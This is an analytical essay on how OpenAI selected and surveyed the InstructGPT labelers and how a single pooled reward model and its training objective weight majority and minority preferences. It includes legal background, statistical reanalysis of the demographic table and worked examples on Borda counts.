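Independent contractors can sue for race discrimination under Section 1981. In *Brown v. J. Kaz* (2009), a federal appeals court let a contractor do so, as three other appeals courts had before it, according to the law firm Ogletree.

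Section 1981 covers race, which the Supreme Court has read to include ancestry, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI would also avoid selecting by sex or age. One possible reason is that a court might have treated the labelers as employees after all. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the federal employment discrimination laws. Under its *Application of EEO Laws to Contingent Workers Placed by Temporary Employment Agencies* (1997), the main question is who has the right to control how the work gets done, whatever the worker is called in the contract. If a staffing firm supplies the workers and its client directs them, both can count as employers.

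The labelers worked full-time, and the researchers' close supervision of them suggests that they were employees. Other relevant facts are unknown, such as who set the hours and who could dismiss a labeler, and it isn't clear that Scale AI worked like a staffing firm in the EEOC's sense. State law seems to add less. OpenAI is based in California, and *Independent Contractors and State Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2020), a memo from the workers' rights organization Better Balance, lists California among the states where contractors have some specific protections but are otherwise unprotected.

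Many labelers lived in Southeast Asia, where American law has less reach. Business Management Daily's *Noncitizens can’t sue for overseas discrimination* describes a 2006 decision in which a federal appeals court held that Section 1981 applies only to discrimination within the United States. According to the EEOC's *Employment Overseas* (2003), an informal letter from the agency's lawyers, Title VII does protect US citizens working abroad for American companies. A labeler in Manila without US citizenship may have had no protection under either law. If so, neither law would have stopped OpenAI from balancing that part of the team, though other countries' laws or the vendors' own rules might have. The company may also have preferred one cautious policy for everyone.

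A good motive would probably not have made race or sex preferences legal. In March 2025, the Justice Department and the EEOC warned employers that an interest in diversity does not excuse such preferences. The warning came years after OpenAI hired its labelers, but the agencies presented it as existing law.

OpenAI's question avoided most of these difficulties by asking what candidates knew, regardless of which groups they belonged to. An American who had lived in Manila for ten years could name Filipino culture as readily as someone born there. Such knowledge may even be closer to what the job required. But the summarization researchers had recommended hiring from the affected groups, and a question about knowledge only partly achieves that, because a person can know which words offend a group without sharing its members' views on what a chatbot should say to them.

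### Skill at noticing harm, or likeness to the researchers

Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI screened candidates for agreement with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Later descriptions sometimes get this wrong. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that OpenAI chose annotators who had a high rate of agreement with each other, 76%. The difference matters because forty people could agree closely with each other and still disagree with OpenAI's staff about what is offensive.

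Agreement with the researchers can be a sign of skill. Suppose there is a correct answer for every item, the researchers give it 90% of the time, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the candidate's. A candidate who is right with probability q then agrees with them at a rate of

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q).

A score of 75% corresponds to a q of about 81%, and higher scores mean higher skill. On these assumptions, selecting for agreement with the researchers is the same as selecting for skill at the task.

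The assumptions fail if the researchers share a blind spot. Suppose 10 of 100 items contain an insult that every researcher misses. A candidate who judges all 100 items correctly scores 90%, while one who shares the researchers' blind spot can score 100%. Both scores are well above the cutoff, so the first candidate would not be rejected for catching the insults. But if the researchers then chose the highest scorers, they would prefer the candidate who missed the same insults they did.

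It also depends on what the labelers were for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons why a developer might act on an annotator's judgment. Take a labeler who says that a joke about immigrants is offensive:

- **Extension.** The labeler is standing in for the developer, who hasn't time to judge every joke. If the developer looks at this one and disagrees, the developer can simply overrule the labeler.
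- **Evidence.** The labeler may know something that the developer doesn't, either about the facts or about how a community would take the joke. The developer now has a reason to reconsider.
- **Authority.** The labeler belongs to a group that has the standing to decide, somewhat like a small legislature. The developer has a reason to follow the group's decision even without believing that it is correct.

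Coyne argues that a developer should hire and check people differently in each case. For extension, it makes sense to hire people who are likely to reproduce the developer's judgments, and to check their labels against the developer's own. For evidence about facts, the developer needs people with relevant knowledge, and agreement among them is a good sign. For evidence about what a community thinks, it can hire a representative sample or people who know the community well, and it should expect disagreement because people within a community disagree. Authority requires a random or representative group and a developer that has accepted that the group may decide. Removing people from such a group because they disagree with the developer would defeat the group's purpose.

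OpenAI's labelers had no authority in this sense. Ouyang and colleagues selected them for their performance and state that the labelers don't represent everyone the models affect.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, citing the 75% cutoff, the comparison of candidates' rankings with the researchers', and the researchers' ratings of the demonstrations. He also quotes Ouyang and colleagues' statement that they are aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". This quotation is weaker support than the screening, because Ouyang and colleagues were admitting that their preferences had an influence, which isn't the same as setting out to copy them. In the original, the quotation is the second item in a list of people who influenced the model, after the labelers and before OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues add that they don't claim any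 of these groups is the right source of preferences.

Coyne also thinks OpenAI's screening was somewhat inconsistent. In his view, the flagging exercise and the self-report suggest that OpenAI wanted evidence, while the rest of the process was built for extension. He calls this kind of conflict "self-defeat", though he considers this case minor. He is right about the self-report, which asked candidates for knowledge that the researchers might lack. But OpenAI scored the flagging exercise against the researchers' own labels, and Coyne himself treats that kind of scoring as typical of extension.

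OpenAI said it wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and such people would be good sources of evidence about those groups. But three of the four screening criteria measured how closely a candidate's judgments matched the researchers', or how much the researchers liked the candidate's writing.

The best defence of screening by agreement starts from an exception that Coyne allows. Developers may want a model to avoid what really harms people or what a community finds offensive, rather than to reflect their personal tastes. A labeler who helps them do this both extends their judgment and provides evidence. If this is what OpenAI's researchers wanted, the answer key tested whether candidates were careful and had understood the task. A 75% cutoff suits this purpose reasonably well because it allows disagreement on a quarter of the items.

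OpenAI also had a practical reason to care about agreement, because it had trouble in 2019 with labelers whose standards differed from the researchers'. Coyne adds that a developer whose labelers only extend its own judgment remains fully responsible for what the model does, whereas one that defers to its labelers can more easily blame them.

This defence works only where the researchers' labels were right. Coyne says that developers who want to track an outside standard should choose annotators who can track it, not annotators who agree with the developers. For ordinary questions of quality, the two criteria would probably select much the same people. They may select different people when the question is about insults aimed at a group that none of the researchers knew well, and there OpenAI had only the self-report to rely on.

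Coyne thinks a developer can reasonably decide matters of style, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral. Whether something is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so he would have developers ask for evidence of the community's views. He would let a representative group decide politically controversial questions. By these criteria, screening for agreement with researchers is easiest to justify in the ranking exercise, where many of the prompts probably asked for stories, emails and the like. It is hardest to justify in the flagging exercise, because OpenAI's definition of sensitive content included politics.

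Coyne describes how Anthropic, another AI company, took a different approach to hiring annotators for a similar project published in 2022. Anthropic chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not filter them by agreement, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It still removed a few people whose work was very poor, and its researchers discussed hard cases with the annotators in an online chat channel, so the researchers' views could still influence the results. The closest equivalent in the InstructGPT project was the group of held-out labelers, who took no screening test but only evaluated finished models. Training a second model on unscreened people's judgments would have shown how much difference the test made, but OpenAI did not do this.

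## What the demographic survey found and how far it can be trusted

Nineteen of the roughly forty labelers answered OpenAI's voluntary, anonymous survey about their backgrounds. Ouyang and colleagues published the answers as percentages in an appendix, and most of what outsiders know about the labelers comes from that one table.

The survey asked labelers which gender and ethnicities they identified with, and for their nationality, age and highest level of education. The percentages below are the published ones. OpenAI didn't publish the numbers of people, so those below are inferred as the whole numbers that best fit the percentages.

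| Question | Answer | Published share | People (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | 50.0% | 9 |
| | Female | 44.4% | 8 |
| | Nonbinary / other | 5.6% | 1 |
| Ethnicity | Southeast Asian | 52.6% | 10 |
| | White / Caucasian | 31.6% | 6 |
| | Latinx | 15.8% | 3 |
| | Black / of African descent | 10.5% | 2 |
| | East Asian | 5.3% | 1 |
| | Middle Eastern | 0% | 0 |
| | Indigenous / Native American / Alaskan Native | 0% | 0 |
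| Nationality | Filipino | 22% | 4 |
| | Bangladeshi | 22% | 4 |
| | American | 17% | 3 |
| | Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean | 5% each | 1 each |
| Age | 18–24 | 26.3% | 5 |
| | 25–34 | 47.4% | 9 |
| | 35–44 | 10.5% | 2 |
| | 45–54 | 10.5% | 2 |
| | 55–64 | 5.3% | 1 |
| | 65 or over | 0% | 0 |
| Education | Less than high school | 0% | 0 |
| | High school | 10.5% | 2 |
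| | Undergraduate degree | 52.6% | 10 |
| | Master's degree | 36.8% | 7 |
| | Doctorate | 0% | 0 |

### From percentages to people

Apart from rounding, the figures for ethnicity, age and education are all multiples of 5.3%, or one person out of 19, so all 19 people probably answered these questions. The gender figures of 50.0%, 44.4% and 5.6% instead match 9, 8 and 1 out of 18, so one person seems to have skipped that question.

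The published nationality percentages add up to only 96%. They fit 18 answers fairly well, because 4 out of 18 is 22% and 3 out of 18 is 17%. However, 1 out of 18 is 5.6%, which should round to 6%, not the published 5%. Dividing by 19 would give the right figure for nationalities with one respondent, but it would give 21% for Filipinos and Bangladeshis instead of 22%, and 16% for Americans instead of 17%. Someone probably made a small rounding mistake. The counts are the same with either divisor, and they add up to 18, so one respondent's nationality is missing from the table.

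The ethnicity figures add up to 115.8%, or 22 answers from 19 people, so at least one person must have chosen more than one. The question allowed for this by asking about "ethnicities" in the plural.

Fourteen of the 19 respondents (73.7%) were under 35, a share that Ouyang and colleagues give as 75%. Seventeen of the 19 had a university degree, so at least 12 of the 14 under 35 were graduates.

The table rarely allows this kind of deduction. OpenAI published the answers to each question separately, so readers can't tell whether the Americans were older than the Filipinos, or whether the people with master's degrees were mostly men. Publishing the combinations would have been more informative, but on a team of forty it would also have revealed the age and education of the one Albanian.

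### Whether the labelers came from the US or Southeast Asia

Ouyang and colleagues sum up the survey by saying that the labelers are quite young, fairly balanced between men and women, and "mostly come from the US or Southeast Asia". The table supports the first two points, but the claim about where the labelers came from is harder to reconcile with it.

The summary is right about nationality only if "Southeast Asia" includes South Asia. The Philippines is the only Southeast Asian country among the respondents' nationalities, and the four Filipinos and three Americans make up 7 of the 18 respondents (39%). Adding the four Bangladeshis and one Indian, who are South Asian, brings the total to 12 (67%).

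The ethnicity answers suggest how this could have happened. Ten people identified as Southeast Asian, though only four were Filipino. The table has no South Asian category, so a Bangladeshi respondent would have had to choose another label, and "Southeast Asian" is probably the closest. If all four Bangladeshis and the Indian chose it, they and the Filipinos account for nine of the ten. The tenth could be the person whose nationality is missing, or an American or Canadian whose family came from the region.

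Some South Asians almost certainly called themselves Southeast Asian, although the table doesn't link ethnicity to nationality and so isn't proof. Ten people chose the label. If none of them were Bangladeshi or Indian, then counting every Filipino, every American, the Canadian and the person of unknown nationality would still give only nine, and the tenth would have to be the Albanian, the Zimbabwean or one of the three South Americans.

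Ethnicity is hard to categorize even when researchers take more care. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people in many countries about their preferences for chatbot answers. They let participants describe their ethnicity in their own words, because no list of categories seemed obvious for a global survey, and got 264 different descriptions. They grouped these with a language model, which sometimes turned a nationality into an ethnicity, for example by classifying "american" as white, so two of the researchers checked the groupings by hand. They also mention that the UK census puts Bangladeshi, Indian, Pakistani and Chinese people together under "Asian". With that category, OpenAI's table would have been vaguer but would not have put Bangladeshis in the wrong region.

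Nationality also doesn't show where people live. Elsewhere in the paper, Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers as mostly English-speaking people "living in the United States or Southeast Asia". A Bangladeshi citizen can live in Kuala Lumpur, so this could be true even though only 7 of 18 respondents had a nationality from either place. The researchers may have known where people lived from the vendors or from working with them every day, but the table has no figures on residence, so it can't be used to check the claim.

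### What the missing replies could change

More than half of the team didn't reply. To see how much this matters, suppose that the team had exactly 40 members and that all 19 respondents belonged to it. If k people gave a particular answer and the answers of u people are missing, the share s of the whole team must satisfy

k/40 ≤ s ≤ (k + u)/40.

The lower limit assumes that none of the missing people would have given the answer, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have. For age and education, u is 21. For nationality and gender, it is 22, because one respondent seems to have skipped each of these questions.

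| Group | Among respondents | Possible number in a team of 40 | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 3 of 18 | 3 to 25 | 7.5% to 62.5% |
| American or Filipino | 7 of 18 | 7 to 29 | 17.5% to 72.5% |
| Filipino or Bangladeshi | 8 of 18 | 8 to 30 | 20% to 75% |
| Female | 8 of 18 | 8 to 30 | 20% to 75% |
| Under 35 | 14 of 19 | 14 to 35 | 35% to 87.5% |
| With a degree | 17 of 19 | 17 to 38 | 42.5% to 95% |

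These ranges give only the lowest and highest possible values. The team would include 25 Americans if all 22 people whose nationality is missing were American, though only 3 of the other 18 were, and just 3 if none of the 22 were. Neither is likely, and the midpoint of 14 isn't a best guess either. The ranges are so wide because they don't depend on any assumption about why people didn't reply.

Estimating how many of the 40 labelers were American requires an assumption about how likely Americans were to answer the survey. If they were as likely as everyone else, about 7 were American (3/18 of 40). If they were half as likely, about 11 were, and if they were twice as likely, about 4 were. Americans would therefore still be a minority of the team if response rates differed moderately, though their share could be much larger than 17%.

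Even if the 18 people who gave a nationality were a random sample of the team, a 95% confidence interval for the number of Americans would run from 3 to 14, or from 7.5% to 35% of the team.

A higher response rate would have helped more than any calculation. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) describes an optional survey of the people who collected conversations for a chatbot model, and 86% of them responded. With 14% of the answers missing, the gap between the lowest and highest possible share of any group is 14 percentage points, compared with 55 for nationality in the InstructGPT survey.

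Whatever the 21 labelers who didn't respond would have said, at least 15 of the 40 weren't American, at least 14 were under 35, and the team included at least ten nationalities.

Evidence from similar projects makes some of the survey's results more believable for the whole team. *LaMDA* reports that people aged 25 to 34 were also overrepresented among Google's crowdworkers, as expected given how Google recruited them. OpenAI hired contractors from Upwork and another vendor for *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser. It reported that they usually had at least an undergraduate degree because the tasks were difficult. A young and well-educated InstructGPT team would fit this pattern. There is no comparable reason to expect that 22% of the labelers missing from the survey were Bangladeshi.

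All of this assumes that the respondents were training labelers. Ouyang and colleagues say only that they sent the survey to "our labelers", and they don't say when. If some held-out labelers also answered it, even the lower limits could be too high.

### The 2020 survey

Stiennon and colleagues had asked their own labelers nearly the same questions during the 2020 summarization project, and 21 replied. The researchers told the labelers that the results would not affect hiring or firing. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues didn't mention giving this assurance, though they may have.

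The counts in this table are again inferred from percentages.

| | 2020 summarization survey | InstructGPT survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 19 |
| American | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Filipino | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Bangladeshi | 0 of 20 | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| White | 9 of 21 (43%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Southeast Asian | 5 of 21 (24%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Female | 13 of 21 (62%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
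| With a degree | 18 of 21 (86%) | 17 of 19 (89%) |

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their labelers were more likely to be White and American. The later InstructGPT respondents were less likely to be either, and they were younger. The surveys used different age brackets, but 14 of the 21 respondents in the 2020 survey were under 40 (67%), while 14 of the 19 InstructGPT respondents were under 35 (74%).

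These differences are some evidence of a real change, but not strong evidence. Across both surveys, 12 of the 38 people who gave a nationality were American. If these 38 people had been split at random into groups of 20 and 18, the smaller group would have contained three or fewer Americans about 6% of the time. This calculation also assumes that the 38 are different people, but at least six labelers worked on both projects and some may have answered both surveys.

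If the change was real, its cause is unclear. OpenAI may have drawn more people from one vendor than before. The screening test may also have contributed, because its question about cultural groups gave OpenAI a reason to choose a more international team without considering nationality directly.

The 2020 survey also helps check the Southeast Asian puzzle. Its numbers match fairly well, with six Filipinos and five people who identified as Southeast Asian. Only one respondent was Indian and none was Bangladeshi. Two people chose "My ethnic identity isn't listed", a row that the InstructGPT table doesn't have. The large surplus of "Southeast Asian" answers appears only in the InstructGPT survey, which had several South Asian respondents, as one would expect if they had no better option to choose.

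### What the table leaves out

The published table doesn't cover the labelers' politics, religion, income or first language. It also leaves out where they lived, which vendor they came through and how much of the data each produced.

These omissions matter if a labeler's background can influence their judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) argues that it can, because people's position in society shapes their experiences, which in turn shape their perspectives. It names gender, social class and ethnicity as the most prominent parts of that position. OpenAI's table covers gender and ethnicity but includes little about class. Education is a poor substitute for class when the respondents come from ten countries, since people with master's degrees may have very different incomes in Dhaka and in Chicago.

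Nationality isn't a reliable way to fill the survey's gaps on religion and politics. Most Bangladeshis are Muslim and most Filipinos are Catholic, but that doesn't show that the team was fairly religious. People who do full-time contract work in English for an American technology company aren't a random sample of their countries, and eight people are too few for national averages to be much of a guide. Researchers can ask about such things directly, with an option not to answer, as Kirk and colleagues did for religion.

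Native English speakers were probably not a majority of the people who answered the InstructGPT survey. Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers as primarily English-speaking, which doesn't mean that they grew up with the language. Fourteen of the 18 who gave a nationality were neither American nor Canadian, and in all eight of their countries most people grow up speaking something other than English. Individuals can differ from their compatriots, but even if the three Americans and the Canadian were all native speakers, at least six of the other 14 would have to be as well to make a majority. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that OpenAI's labelers were fluent in English and that most were native speakers, but that was a separate project.

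For anyone interested in the model, the survey's most serious omission is how much each person contributed. The survey counts everyone once, but the training data contains more judgments from people who worked more. OpenAI reported in *WebGPT* that 56 contractors supplied the data and that the top five produced around half of it. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), a review of research on training language models with human feedback, reports that 20 people contributed 80% of the feedback in a 2022 project by Bai and colleagues.

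If five of forty InstructGPT labelers produced half of the data in equal shares, each of them would account for 10% of it, and each of the other 35 for about 1.4%. If the three American respondents were all in the top five, they would have supplied 30% of the data while making up 7.5% of the team. If none of them was, they would have supplied about 4%. The demographic table would be the same in both cases.

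InstructGPT's data was probably less lopsided than this, because its labelers worked on the project full-time. But people join and leave at different times and work at different speeds. OpenAI would have had to publish the number of labels by nationality, or at least by person, to show whose judgments the model mostly learned from.

OpenAI still disclosed more than most developers. The 2023 review found that only nine of the 50 papers it covered gave solid documentation of the people involved, such as a demographic breakdown. The 2020 summarization paper and the InstructGPT paper were among them.

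### How later papers misread the table

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose the values and data for their language models, describes the labelers as "based predominately in SE Asia (53%) and U.S (17%)". The 53% comes from a question about ethnicity and the 17% from one about nationality, so neither shows where the labelers were based. The figures also can't be added together, because an American with Filipino parents could be counted in both. The 53% probably includes Bangladeshis too, although Bangladesh is in South Asia. Ouyang and colleagues are partly to blame for the confusion, since they wrote that the labelers lived in Southeast Asia and the United States but gave no figures for where they lived.

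Lodoen and Orchard write that OpenAI's annotators are predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals, who make up "50% of all crowd workers". The published figures are 22% each, or 44% in total, which is 8 of the 18 people who gave a nationality. These were the two largest groups, but together they were not a majority. The 44% applies only to the respondents, and the share of the whole team could be anything from 20% to 75%. The figure is an even weaker guide to the many other people who have labeled data for OpenAI on different projects.

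Lodoen and Orchard also name people aged 25 to 34 as a predominant group. That was the largest age group, but its 9 members were again slightly less than half of the 19 respondents. The majority who were under 35 includes people younger than 25.

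## How many people's judgments became one reward model

OpenAI trained one reward model on the rankings of all the training labelers. The model takes in a prompt and an answer, but not the identity of the labeler who judged the answer, so it gives each answer a single score even where labelers disagreed.

### One labeler per prompt

For cost reasons, Ouyang and colleagues usually had only one labeler rank the four to nine answers to a prompt. The training data therefore usually include only that labeler's opinion and don't show whether the rest of the team would have disagreed.

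Suppose 28 of 40 labelers would prefer answer A and 12 would prefer answer B. If one randomly chosen labeler ranks the pair, there is a 30% chance that the data will show a preference for B, with no sign that this is the minority view. The reward model can learn the 70–30 split only from many similar prompts ranked by different people. That is realistic for common requests, such as short stories. But if a subject comes up in only five prompts, each ranked by a randomly chosen labeler, there is about a 16% chance that at least three of the rankings will reflect the minority's preference.

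Ouyang and colleagues list as a limitation that most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor. They write that several labels per example could show where contractors disagree and where one model is unlikely to suit them all. But with five labelers per prompt and the same amount of work, OpenAI would have had about 6,600 training prompts instead of 33,207.

Each answer in a ranking appears in up to eight comparisons, so comparisons from the same ranking are correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, this correlation also caused the reward model to overfit (it memorized its training data and got worse on new data) after a single pass. They fixed this by treating all the comparisons from a prompt as one training item.

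### The loss function

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Here the loss is

loss(θ) = −[1 / C(K, 2)] · E [ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the labeler preferred, and y_l the other answer.
- r_θ(x, y) is the reward model's score for an answer, and θ stands for the model's parameters.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two scores into a probability.
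- K is the number of answers in the ranking, and C(K, 2) the number of pairs they form.
- E means the average over the dataset of comparisons.

The formula treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a labeler prefers the first answer. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 0.85 means 70%, and 3 means 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Dividing by C(K, 2) gives a ranking of nine answers the same weight as a ranking of four.

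In the 28-to-12 example, let d be A's score minus B's. Over many comparisons of this kind, the average loss is

−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d).

The average loss is smallest, at 0.61, when σ(d) = 0.7, so a well-fitted reward model puts A ahead by d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A model that put A ahead by 3 would have a lower loss on the majority's comparisons but a much higher loss on the minority's, raising its average loss to 0.95.

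The minority still influences the gap at this point, because it would be much larger if all 40 people preferred A. But the reward model would learn the same gap of 0.85 whether two groups consistently disagreed or all 40 people were unsure and each chose A seven times out of ten.

The researchers also dropped ties from training, although OpenAI's labeling website encouraged labelers to mark a tie when two answers were of similar quality. Suppose 14 of 40 labelers prefer A, 6 prefer B and 20 see no difference. Without the ties, the split is again 70–30 and the reward gap is again 0.85. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer would give 60–40 and a gap of 0.41.

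### How reinforcement learning magnifies a majority

Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to raise this score, minus a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. For two possible answers, the best balance between the two is easy to work out. Let s be the supervised model's probability of giving A, p the trained model's, and β the weight of the penalty. The average score minus the average penalty is highest when

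ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = ln[ s / (1 − s) ] + d/β.

The optimum therefore multiplies the odds of A by e^(d/β). With OpenAI's β of 0.02, d/β is about 42, so the multiplier is about e⁴², or roughly two billion billion. Even if the supervised model had been a million times more likely to give B than A, the theoretical optimum would give A over a trillion times as often as B.

A small β has this effect because dividing the reward by 0.02 raises the majority's odds to the 50th power. The table shows the result for three splits, assuming the supervised model gives both answers equally often.

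| Labelers for A and B | Score gap | How often the optimum gives B if β = 1 | How often if β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 and 19 | 0.10 | 47.5% | 0.7% |
| 24 and 16 | 0.41 | 40% | 1 time in 640 million |
| 28 and 12 | 0.85 | 30% | practically never |

With a β of 1, the model would reproduce the team's division of opinion. With OpenAI's value of 0.02, two more votes for one answer almost eliminate the other. The researchers chose 0.02 because they tried a range of values and human ratings of the answers were best at around 0.01 to 0.02, not because of this effect. Ratings were poor at 0, which means no penalty, and at 2, where the optimum would multiply the odds of A by only 1.5.

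The figure of e⁴² describes the objective's optimum, and real training stops well short of it. OpenAI's 256,000 rounds made only 500 batches of 512, and the training algorithm discourages large changes in an answer's probability in any one update. The language model learns only from answers it writes, so it can't move towards an A it never produces. It also uses the same parameters for every prompt, and the GPT-3 training text that OpenAI mixed in pulled them in other directions. The reward model's scores are also only estimates.

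Training didn't have to favor the majority's answer by much for the minority's answer to become rare in practice. A developer can set a language model to pick the most probable next token every time, as OpenAI did in its automatic tests. At that setting, if one answer has a 60% chance and the only alternative has 40%, the alternative will usually not appear at all.

This does little harm for most customer requests. If 12 people would have preferred a different ending to a story about a bear, they still get a good story. It matters more when the two answers take different sides on a moral question, because the model then gives everyone the majority's side without any sign that almost a third of the team disagreed.

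### Pooling as a voting rule

With more than two answers, the pooled result can differ from what a majority prefers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the reward model's input. This includes the labeler's identity and, in OpenAI's case, the version of the instructions in use that week, since the researchers kept revising them.

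They prove that a reward model trained with this kind of loss ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that long predates machine learning. The Borda count of an answer a is, up to a constant, its average chance of winning a comparison:

BC(a) = average over the other answers b of the probability that a random labeler prefers a to b.

The theorem says that the reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b).

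Suppose a user asks for a toast to a retiring colleague, and the models produce a teasing one, a warm one and a dull one. Of 40 labelers, 24 rank them teasing, warm, dull, from best to worst. The other 16 dislike teasing and rank them warm, dull, teasing.

| Toast | Beats teasing | Beats warm | Beats dull | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Warm | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
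| Dull | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The teasing toast beats each of the others by 24 votes to 16, but the warm toast has the highest Borda count. The best-fitting scores put the warm toast about 0.3 above the teasing one, which implies that 42% of labelers prefer teasing to warm, when 60% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other head-to-head.

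Whether it is a failure here is debatable. Nobody ranked the warm toast last, while 16 people ranked the teasing one last, and many hosts would choose the warm toast for that reason. It is odder that the dull toast changed the outcome, since the teasing toast would have beaten the warm one 24 to 16 without it. Most of the answers that InstructGPT's labelers ranked came from the supervised models, so the bad answers those models happened to write could affect which of the good ones scored highest.

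Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose seeing the information costs 80% of users 1 point of benefit each and gives the other 20% 50 points each. The average user gains 9.2 points, but the reward model is trained on comparisons that favor leaving the information out by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

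The labelers' quality scores from 1 to 7 came closer to recording how strong their preferences were. A reward model fitted to those scores would have estimated an average rating instead of a Borda count. But one person's 5 can be another's 7, and people with extreme reactions would have had more influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

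The theorem describes an idealized case with unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Each of OpenAI's rankings did cover every pair of its answers, apart from ties. But the answers came from language models, which produce some kinds of answer far more often than others, and usually one person ranked them. *Open Problems* also cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast range of possible answers and changes as the data come in. So the Borda count is a good guide to the general direction in which pooling judgments shifts the scores, but we can't use it to work out how InstructGPT's reward model scored the answers to a particular prompt.

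If disagreement is the same kind of random noise for every answer, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks the answers by their average value to people. Ordinary differences in taste between two decent summaries may roughly fit this assumption, but reactions to a joke that amuses most people and humiliates a few do not.

The Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport. If the 24 people who like teasing had falsely ranked the warm toast last, the teasing toast would have won. OpenAI's labelers had little to gain from misreporting, and there is no evidence that they tried it.

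Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people are likely to disagree. They tested it on a public dataset in which some people had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture. The drop revealed that the mixture contained two standards, although the model had no information about which standard each comparison used. OpenAI's reward model gave each answer a single score, which could not show this kind of disagreement.

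### How often the labelers agreed

OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the held-out labelers, who were not screened, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high given how complex the task was, and compare them with the 73 ± 4% agreement between researchers in the 2020 summarization project.

An agreement rate of 72.6% could come from very different teams of labelers. If the labelers split in the same proportion, q to 1 − q, on every comparison, two of them would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 72.6% when q is about 84%, or roughly 33 people against 7. The labelers could also have been unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 55%. In the first case, a few labelers dissent on nearly every comparison. In the second, the reward model has nothing to learn from more than half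 of the comparisons.

The unscreened labelers agreed with one another more than the screened ones did, which may seem strange because the screening test selected people for agreement with the researchers. The difference is hard to attribute to chance. One possible explanation is that the groups judged different material. Held-out labelers only evaluated models, and it is easy to choose between a GPT-3 answer that ignores the instruction and an InstructGPT answer that follows it. If the figure for the training labelers includes rankings made for training, many of those rankings compared similar answers from similar models. The two rates therefore don't show that screening made the team less consistent, but they also don't support the idea that it made the team more consistent.

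### Two tests on people outside the training data

With so few labelers, the models could have learned the quirks of particular people. OpenAI checked for this in two ways.

The first was the test with the held-out labelers, who, like the training labelers, preferred all three sizes of InstructGPT to GPT-3.

For the second, the researchers divided the comparison data into five groups of labelers, with about the same amount of data in each. They trained a reward model on four of the groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the one left out. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in the left-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers in the groups they had trained on. (Appendix E.2 of the paper appears to swap the two labels, attaching the higher figure to predictions across groups. The main text's version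 makes more sense, since a model should do better on people it has learned from.)

The reward models' accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6% when they were tested on new people's judgments. Guessing would give 50%, so they kept 88% of their advantage over chance, and most of what they had learned was common to the team.

Both accuracies are better than they look, because no model can perfectly predict the judgments of people who disagree with one another. If the labelers split 33 to 7 on every comparison, a model that always sided with the majority would be right 84% of the time. If they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be about 73%, almost exactly what the reward models achieved.

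These results are evidence against overfitting to individual labelers. They reveal much less about views the whole team shared, because the held-out labelers came from the same vendors and everyone in the five groups had passed the same screening test. If all five groups shared a blind spot, a reward model could learn it without losing accuracy.

Average accuracy over all prompts can also hide a failure on the few that matter most here. If a reward model did no better than chance when predicting new people's judgments on the 6.9% of ranking prompts tagged as sensitive, but lost no accuracy on the rest, its overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points, well within the 2.8-point drop that OpenAI observed. The same failure on the 1.1% of prompts that asked for a moral judgment would lower overall accuracy by a quarter of a point, which is less than the margin of error. Separate accuracies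 for sensitive prompts would have shown whether the model failed on them.

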